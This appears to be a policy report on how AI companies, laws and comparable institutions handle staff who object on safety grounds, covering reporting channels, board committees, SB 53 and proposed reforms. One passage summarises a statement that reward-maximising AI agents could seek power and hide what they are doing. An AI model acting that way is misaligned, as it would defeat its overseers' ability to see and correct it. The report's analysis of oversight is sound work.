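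In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli compared a little over 70 of the largest American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010, using an index of how strong and independent each one's risk management was. Most of the index concerned whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The index also rose if the board's risk committee met often and had an independent member with banking experience.

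Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. Over the whole period, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next. One measure of tail risk was the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days. Tail risk is relevant to AI, where the main worry is also a rare and very large loss.

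A cautious board may both appoint a strong risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the officer may not be the reason the bank takes less risk. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to correct for this by comparing each bank with itself in other years. This removes the effect of any caution that stays the same over time, but not the effect of a new chief executive who hires a risk officer and sells the riskiest business in the same year. A bank that plans to take more risk also has more reason to hire a powerful risk officer, which would make risk officers look less useful than they are.

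The study provides evidence about rank and pay, but not about whether risk officers dissented or believed in the bank's strategy. Outsiders could still use it as a reason to ask an AI company how the pay and rank of its head of safety compare with those of the people who run its products.

### Companies whose staff report more

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, examines reporting by ordinary employees. It uses data from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines and websites for reporting misconduct, covering well over a million reports from roughly a thousand American public companies.

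Stubben and Welch found that a company one standard deviation above the average in its use of its reporting system had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20% less to settle them. More reports therefore do not necessarily mean that a company is in trouble.

The number of reports, R, depends on both the number of incidents, M, and the share of them that employees report, s:

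R = M × s.

A company with 100 incidents whose employees report 20% of them receives 20 reports, while one with 50 incidents whose employees report 60% receives 30. The second company's hotline record looks worse, although it had half as many incidents. The results make sense if companies differ more in their employees' willingness to report than in how much goes wrong.

The hotline data do not show that a company could avoid lawsuits by installing a hotline, since every company studied already had one. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and give people less reason to sue. Some internal systems may also keep complaints out of court without solving the underlying problem. Many hotline reports concern personnel matters such as bullying, and few resemble an evaluator's claim that a new AI model is too dangerous to release.

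If OpenAI is like the companies in this study, its board should be more concerned by a year with no hotline reports than by a year with fifty.

### Public dissent at the Environmental Protection Agency

Procedures like these rely on leaders being willing to hear dissent, and in 2025 the leaders of the US Environmental Protection Agency were not. On 30 June, a group of staff published a "declaration of dissent" addressed to the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, accusing his leadership of ignoring scientific findings, undermining public trust and creating a culture of fear. More than 170 employees signed by name and about 100 others signed anonymously.

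Within days the agency put about 140 of the signatories on leave while it investigated. It said it had zero tolerance for career officials who undermined the administration's agenda, and objected to their use of official job titles. That summer it began dismissing some signatories and suspended others without pay. Several of those dismissed have challenged the decision.

The agency's leaders had some grounds for complaint. Voters had elected a president who promised to change environmental policy, and an official who publicly attacks that policy under her job title may make it harder to carry out. But the signatories said the leaders had abandoned the agency's mission of protecting health and the environment, much as Leike and Hitzig said of OpenAI. They did not reject the mission itself. Although civil servants are harder to dismiss than most private employees, those who signed anonymously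 had judged the risk correctly.

The declaration tested whether people could openly dissent from the leadership's whole direction, which is what the most serious critics of an AI company want to do. Because it was a public statement, it didn't test an internal procedure like the nuclear regulator's.

More than 280 current and former NASA employees and outside experts signed a similar declaration that summer, criticising budget cuts and weaker safety protections, according to FLYING's *NASA Personnel Warn of 'Dire' Consequences of Proposed Cuts*. They opposed any change to the technical authority system that was not meant to improve safety. They had noticed that the system, which protects against pressure from managers, still depends on leaders who are free to redesign it.

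### Which features AI companies share

The arrangements with the best record separate the person who raises a concern from the person whose schedule it threatens. NASA does this by paying its technical authorities from a different budget, and the banks with lower losses did it by giving their risk officers rank and money. Neither the studies nor the cases prove that the separation caused the better results, but Columbia is a good example of what happens without it. The safety staff were present, but nobody expected them to oppose the managers. OpenAI's safety teams depend on a chief executive who is also responsible for the product and can reorganise them, so in this respect they resemble NASA's safety staff in 2003 more than its engineers today.

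Both NASA and the nuclear regulator also let dissenters appeal to someone senior to the person who overruled them and get a recorded answer. Anthropic comes closer to this than OpenAI, but its board and trustees normally see internal criticism of a Risk Report only after the decision.

Some of the differences are harder to fix. NASA's engineers have written requirements for each part of a spacecraft, so everybody can see when a manager waives one. AI companies write their own safety thresholds, revise them often, and rely on judgement to decide whether a model has crossed one. An evaluator may therefore be unable to name the rule that a launch would break. The nuclear regulator's staff also work for a government body that gains nothing from selling electricity, whereas an evaluator at OpenAI or Anthropic works for the company that sells the model.

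Outsiders can also learn from NASA's failures because official investigators took sworn testimony and published the emails they read, including Rocha's unsent message. AI companies have let outside groups investigate particular incidents, but largely on the companies' own terms, and an email that an OpenAI evaluator decided not to send in 2026 will probably never become public.

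## What AI companies' policies and the law promise staff who object

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish rules for employees who want to report a danger, though neither has a dissent procedure as developed as NASA's. California and the European Union protect some of these reports by law. People who can say that somebody has broken a rule get much more protection than employees who think the company is following its rules but still heading for a disaster.

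### Anthropic's reporting channel

Staff at Anthropic can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously if they wish. They can send the report to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to another executive, and Anthropic promises at least one who does not work under that officer. The choice matters because the officer also approves launches and may have made the disputed decision. If the complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, one of the recipients must be a board member.

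Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, record what it finds and protect the employee who made the report from retaliation. Every quarter it updates the board on all such reports, including those it could not substantiate, so an executive cannot easily hide a complaint from the board by rejecting it. If an investigation confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

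In March 2026 Anthropic published an update that added channels and a way to ask informally whether something would break the policy. The informal option is probably useful, because an employee who is unsure of the rules can check them without accusing anybody. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two further channels, an emergency system for harmful uses of its products and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements.

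Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage present or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Any non-disparagement clause it offers must exempt safety concerns and must not be secret. OpenAI's exit agreements before 2024 would have met neither condition. However, the promise covers only safety, so a former employee who wanted to criticise a military contract might have to argue that it was a safety matter. She would also still be bound by confidentiality.

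The reporting channel covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, pointed out that an earlier version was not a complete whistleblowing policy, and that Anthropic handled other misconduct under unpublished policies. Many of the Responsible Scaling Policy's requirements are also procedural. Anthropic must explain in each Risk Report why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. An employee who finds the explanation weak has no breach to report, though she can criticize it in the internal feedback on the draft.

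### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) divides reports into two kinds. The first is misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or a deliberate breach of the company's safety rules. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two working days, gives it to an investigator without a conflict of interest, and normally sends the employee an update within 30 days.

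The second kind is an "AI Safety Concern", meaning any good-faith worry that a model or product could harm customers or society. OpenAI prefers staff to raise these through their normal work. If that fails, they can go to the Compliance team, anonymously or not. Compliance then asks experts whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. It may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It may also conclude that the company has already made a business or policy decision with the appropriate people involved. OpenAI emphasises that this is not a formal investigation. It sets no deadline for the review and promises to notify the employee when the review ends, but does not promise to explain the outcome.

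OpenAI says it treats the two differently because people need a lot of context to judge a safety concern. That is fair, since a compliance officer cannot decide whether a model is good enough at hacking to be dangerous. Asking whether the right people have the facts would have helped in 1986, when the officials who could have stopped Challenger's launch had not heard about the engineers' objection. But it helps much less when leaders have heard the objection and disagree with it.

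The ban on retaliation covers subtle penalties, such as isolating someone, as well as dismissal and demotion, and it protects any employee who reasonably believes her concern needs more attention. But OpenAI excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. A company needs some exclusion like this, because otherwise poor workers could protect themselves by filing complaints. However, the best-documented penalties for speaking up are a reputation for negativity and the low ratings that follow, and a manager can sincerely regard such a rating as honest feedback.

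Staff may also report to an outside government body, such as Congress or the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline, without telling OpenAI first. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, is not a government body. The same policy lists using unapproved communication channels and disclosing information without authorisation as misconduct. On paper, the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 would have been better protected if they had contacted a senator than if they had discussed their work with an outside evaluator on Signal.

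AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rated OpenAI's January policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had given OpenAI detailed criticism of the 2024 version, and the company acted on some of it.

### The committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, but the Safety and Security Committee has real power, at least formally. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, controlled by its nonprofit, in October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee may halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The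 committee belongs to the nonprofit and may not move to the business (Delaware News, 2025).

Zico Kolter, the chairman, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more data had caused several other delays. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, but points out that outsiders don't know when or why the delays happened. It also found no public sign that the committee has any staff of its own. The committee's members are part-time, so they depend on the company for the information they need.

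OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the committee on 9 September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government on testing AI models. The OpenAI Foundation, as OpenAI's nonprofit is now called, said he would join its board and be a non-voting observer on the board of the business. It also said that in his government job he would stay out of all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI.

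In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), Christiano writes that AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI research, perhaps within months and perhaps not for several years. Those systems would then build better ones. Algorithms could improve more within six months than in the past decade, and he thinks the result would be superintelligence. Companies train their agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

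The appointment gives the committee a sincere dissenter with some authority, a combination that none of the experiments on groups tested. Christiano joined because he thinks OpenAI could do a lot to reduce the risk, so he does not oppose the whole enterprise. Some readers who replied to his statement thought he would lose his independence, and one argued that his association with OpenAI would stop him from speaking honestly about AI companies. Another thought it reasonable for some people to give up their public voice to talk sense to a powerful institution. A third asked whether he had signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021 and never disclosed it. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and said he owned no shares in the company.

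He asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify, but his own effect on the committee will be hard to verify unless OpenAI publishes what the committee does.

### Google DeepMind, and what remains unpublished

Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against anyone who reports a possible breach of the code, company policy or the law, and gives staff a helpline. It applies to every Google employee and was not written with frontier models in mind. It does not specify who would review an evaluator's objection to a launch, or how the objection could reach the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind left the important reviews to internal councils and gave dissenting staff no separate right to address those councils.

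Many of its researchers work in London, where a more general British law may help them. It protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and report it to their employer in the public interest, even if they can't show that anyone broke a law.

The other two companies also keep some important documents private. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its right of approval, or the board resolution that defines its authority, so outsiders cannot tell what counts as a "safety and security" decision. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic regularly publishes how many concerns its staff raise or what becomes of them. AIWI has asked all the frontier companies to release their whistleblowing policies. Drew thought, in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, that OpenAI's example might put pressure on the rest.

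### What the law covers

The former and current employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 complained that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* reports. Many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. Legislators have since tried to close this gap in two ways, by making more kinds of carelessness illegal and by protecting people who report a danger whether or not it is illegal.

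| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Directive covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 | A bill before the US Congress, introduced in May 2025 |
| Who it covers | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees, applicants, contractors and others | Employees and contractors, including former ones |
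| Concerns that count | A breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU law | A breach of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |
| Remedy | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees for an employee who wins | Compensation and other remedies under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

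SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a frontier company. If complying meant delaying a launch at a cost of $1 billion, ten maximum fines would total 1% of that.

An employee who reports under SB 53 needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but she doesn't have to be right. If she later sues and shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps employees a good deal in disputes like OpenAI's in October, where outsiders could not tell which of two possible motives was the real one. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to raise a concern covered by the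 Act.

SB 53 defines a covered employee narrowly, so Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, might not have qualified. Older Californian law protects any employee who tells the government or a superior about a breach of a statute, and those statutes now include SB 53. It would not have protected a warning that Anthropic was lawfully racing towards disaster. SB 53 also requires the risk to be catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. An ethics reviewer who finds that a hiring tool discriminates against women must rely on other laws.

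SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who can act on them, but not conversations with METR or a journalist. The EU directive protects disclosure to the press in a few circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public or a regulator's failure to act in time. It also requires the employer to show that a penalty had nothing to do with the report. But OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research in California, so relatively few of their safety staff can rely on the directive.

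The proposed American law would cover more people than SB 53 and offer them more money. Employees would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to a federal court if the department took more than 180 days to decide. They could not sign these rights away, even in an agreement to settle disputes by private arbitration. Congress has not passed the bill, so these protections are not yet in force. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the present Congress ends in January 2027.

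### A launch that breaks the company's own rules

Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model on Friday, but the Safety Advisory Group has not yet decided whether the model's safeguards are good enough. An evaluator believes this breaks the Preparedness Framework. Does it also break the law?

In California, a company that breaks its own published safety framework would seem to break the law, since SB 53 makes the framework binding. In February 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in this way when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that the law only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it (Fortune, 2026). The dispute was partly about whether OpenAI's rules were clear.

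In May, however, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) said that it explains how the company meets legal requirements such as SB 53, and that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework and found that it omits, among other things, the advisory group's responsibility for deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. If that reading is correct, Friday's launch could break OpenAI's main safety rules without breaking any law. Anthropic similarly has a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

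Having two documents is defensible, because a company that could be fined for breaking any safety promise would make fewer promises. But an evaluator then has to know which document a launch violates before she knows whether the law protects her.

OpenAI handles her complaint differently depending on whether the breach was deliberate. The company lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an example of a safety concern, but it treats intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct. If she has an email in which a manager says that the launch cannot wait for the advisory group, she can ask for an investigation. If the manager forgot, Compliance reviews her complaint instead. Either way, she should get an update within 30 days, which is quick by the nuclear regulator's standards but could be after the model's release on Friday.

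Only the chief executive or the Safety and Security Committee can be sure of stopping the release, and she has no right to make Compliance forward her concern to the committee. She could write to Kolter or Christiano herself. The policy doesn't forbid this, and Korbak and colleagues say that Balesni had discussed his work on monitoring with board members. Still, an evaluator who has never met a director may hesitate to bypass everyone else when only an informal custom supports it, particularly after what happened to Balesni.

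If the same thing happened at Anthropic, for example if a team released a model without the approval the Responsible Scaling Policy requires, she could report it as noncompliance. The company would have to investigate, and the board would hear about it by the end of the quarter. She would be more assured of an answer than at OpenAI, but she would not get it any sooner.

She has three possible arguments under SB 53. She is protected if she reasonably believes that the launch also breaks the Frontier Governance Framework, even if a lawyer would disagree. She is also protected if her tests give her reason to think that the model poses a specific danger of catastrophe, but a missing review is not enough by itself. If OpenAI announced on Friday that the model had passed all its safety reviews, she could report the announcement, because SB 53 forbids misleading statements about how a company manages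 catastrophic risk.

If she works in the EU, she could argue that skipping the review breached OpenAI's duty under the AI Act to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its most capable models. Congress has not passed the federal bill, so it would not help her yet. Even if it had passed, she would have to show a substantial danger or a breach of federal law.

So she can probably raise the problem without breaking any rule, and has a fair chance of legal protection if she words her objection well. But whichever route she takes, nobody has to decide before Friday. At NASA she could ask each higher level in turn for a decision. The most useful change for someone in her position would be a rule that delays a release by a few days when a qualified evaluator objects in writing that the company has skipped a required step.

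### An employee who wants the company to stop

Now suppose a second evaluator thinks that every step has been followed and that OpenAI should stop building frontier AI altogether.

Her view counts as an AI safety concern because she believes in good faith that the company's technology could harm society, so OpenAI promises not to punish her for raising it. But compliance could properly close the review after finding that the leaders know the argument, have considered it and disagree. In its policy, OpenAI tells staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong", and asks those who dislike an outcome to reflect on whether the decision came from good intentions, sound reasoning and meaningful debate.

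The conditions that the attorneys general imposed give her a better argument. On questions of safety, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and the mission's official wording does not require the company to build AGI itself. If she could persuade the Safety and Security Committee that no frontier model can be released consistently with the mission, it could not reject her argument on the grounds that shareholders would lose money. But the committee's known powers cover releases and safety practices, and the full board would have to decide whether to close down the research.

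OpenAI has also promised to publish its charter and follow its principles. The charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI first. This is the nearest thing to a promise to stop building AGI, but it would not satisfy an employee who objects to anyone building it. She could fairly ask how OpenAI would carry out the commitment, as Not For Private Gain has.

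At Anthropic, she has no noncompliance to report. She could criticize the company's case for going ahead in her feedback on a Risk Report, and the board and the trustees would see that feedback. If she resigned, Anthropic's promise on non-disparagement would let her repeat the argument in public. Coxon's former colleagues endorsed parts of his warning while still employed there, so the company evidently tolerates some criticism from staff. However, no written rule requires anyone to reply to it.

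The statutes protect her even less. The AI Act regulates frontier AI but does not ban it, so building it does not breach the Act. SB 53 and the federal bill both require a specific danger. A belief that superintelligence will probably kill everyone describes an enormous danger, but a court might not find it specific unless she could connect it to something the company's models have done. Her best legal protection may come from Californian laws, not specific to AI, that stop employers from controlling their employees' political activities. If she campaigned in her own time for a ban on superintelligence, OpenAI might find it harder to dismiss her lawfully than if she had only argued with her manager. These laws would not protect her if she revealed company secrets while campaigning.

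A statute probably could not do much more. If the law protected every employee who thought her employer should not exist, a company could never move one off sensitive work, even when it had good reason to distrust her. Neither company gives staff who object a right to a serious reply, though that would be easier to defend than a right to prevail.

### Embedded outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. After dismissing the three researchers, OpenAI said publicly that it was still finalising the contracts, according to Financial Express. OpenAI announced the arrangement in November.

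Outside evaluation helps an employee who objects mainly by letting someone outside her chain of command see the same evidence. An evaluator at METR does not need a promotion from OpenAI but does need continued access, and may soften a criticism to keep it, much as the adviser in the pandering model recommends what her chief will accept. A contract that the company could not end early without giving public reasons would reduce this temptation.

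Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports offer a sensible standard of independence. Reviewers may not own a stake in the company or have close personal relationships with its staff, and they should not come from organisations that depend entirely on such work for their income. The trustees must approve them. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic must arrange a review when a Risk Report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out something important, or when the trustees ask for one. Anthropic could apply the same rules to embedded evaluators.

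The companies object to embedded evaluators mainly because every outsider with access could leak. This is a serious objection, given how hard OpenAI has found it to keep secrets among its own staff. Embedded evaluators also take up the time of the engineers who answer their questions. But they could make leaks less likely, since employees who trust an evaluator have less reason to call a journalist. That depends on whether employees can speak to the evaluator privately, which they often cannot do under OpenAI's November arrangement.

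### Elected directors and works councils

German law already requires many companies to have the works councils and elected directors that Brookings suggests for AI companies. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must give half the seats on their supervisory board to employees' representatives, although the shareholders' side normally has the casting vote. Anthropic has enough employees that this rule would apply to it if it were a German company.

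OpenAI could have a staff-elected director through a simple formal change. The nonprofit appoints the directors of the business, so it could agree to appoint whomever the staff elected. Like the other directors, the staff's choice would have to set aside the value of everyone's shares, including theirs, when voting on safety. That might disappoint some of the staff who elected her.

An elected director represents the majority of employees, which at OpenAI sided with Altman in 2023. If the purpose is to protect dissent about safety, it would make more sense to let safety and ethics staff choose the director, or to reserve them seats on a works council. But other employees might reasonably ask why one department should get its own director.

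Companies worry that sharing power would slow them down in a race. The Brookings commentary replies that well-designed consultation can make a company faster. That may be true of product design, but it is a strange defence of a council whose most valuable act might be to delay a launch. It would be more honest to admit that the council would cause some delay, which could be kept to days if it had a right to be consulted but no veto.

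### Pay that does not depend on launches

A company could pay its safety staff in cash or in shares of other companies, so that they would not lose money by recommending a delay. If it had 200 safety staff who each received $300,000 a year in its own shares, replacing those shares with cash would cost $60 million a year. That is very little for a company hoping to be worth $2 trillion, and the company would keep the shares.

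Staff might be harder to satisfy. People who expect the shares to triple will not want to swap them for cash at today's price, and a good evaluator could move to a model-training team to get shares again. Unvested shares also help companies keep people, so a company that stopped granting them to evaluators might lose some of its most experienced ones to rivals. And many current staff already own shares they cannot freely sell.

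There is little direct evidence that company shares keep safety staff silent, so this reform should probably come after a cheaper one. A company could first have someone who isn't responsible for a launch rate evaluators on the quality of their tests and reasoning, not on whether the product team found them helpful. This follows from Prendergast's model of yes-men and from how NASA funds its technical authorities. If an evaluator wasted his time, a product manager could still complain to her boss, but the boss would have less reason to take his side.

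### Public replies to internal objections

The last proposal is to copy the nuclear regulator by publishing serious objections together with the company's replies. Of all the proposals, this one would most help the evaluator who wants OpenAI to stop. It would not make OpenAI stop, but the leaders would have to explain in writing why they disagreed, and readers could see whether they had answered her argument or a weaker one.

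The procedure would take a modest amount of work if it were limited to serious disagreements. Fifty objections a year, each taking three people one week, would require 150 weeks of work, or about three full-time employees. Protecting secrets is a bigger problem. A reply that explains why a safeguard is adequate may help an attacker defeat it, and a description of a new training method may help a rival. A published objection would also be useful evidence for anyone who later sues, or for an attorney general trying to prove that the company knew about a danger. Leaders who expect this may discourage staff from putting objections in writing.

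Anthropic partly solves the secrecy problem in its Risk Reports by marking each redaction and aiming to give a brief reason for it. A company could publish objections in the same way, with the author's consent, and let an outside reviewer check that the redactions did not remove the main point of an objection. The legal problem is harder because a company cannot know in advance whether a record of objections will protect it by showing that it was careful or expose it as careless.

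A smaller step would avoid most of these drawbacks. OpenAI must report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. That report could include how many safety concerns staff escalated, how many reached the advisory group or the board committee, and how many changed a decision. Anthropic gives its board some of this information every quarter and could publish the totals. Employees deciding whether to raise a concern would then have better information than rumours about colleagues who had done so.
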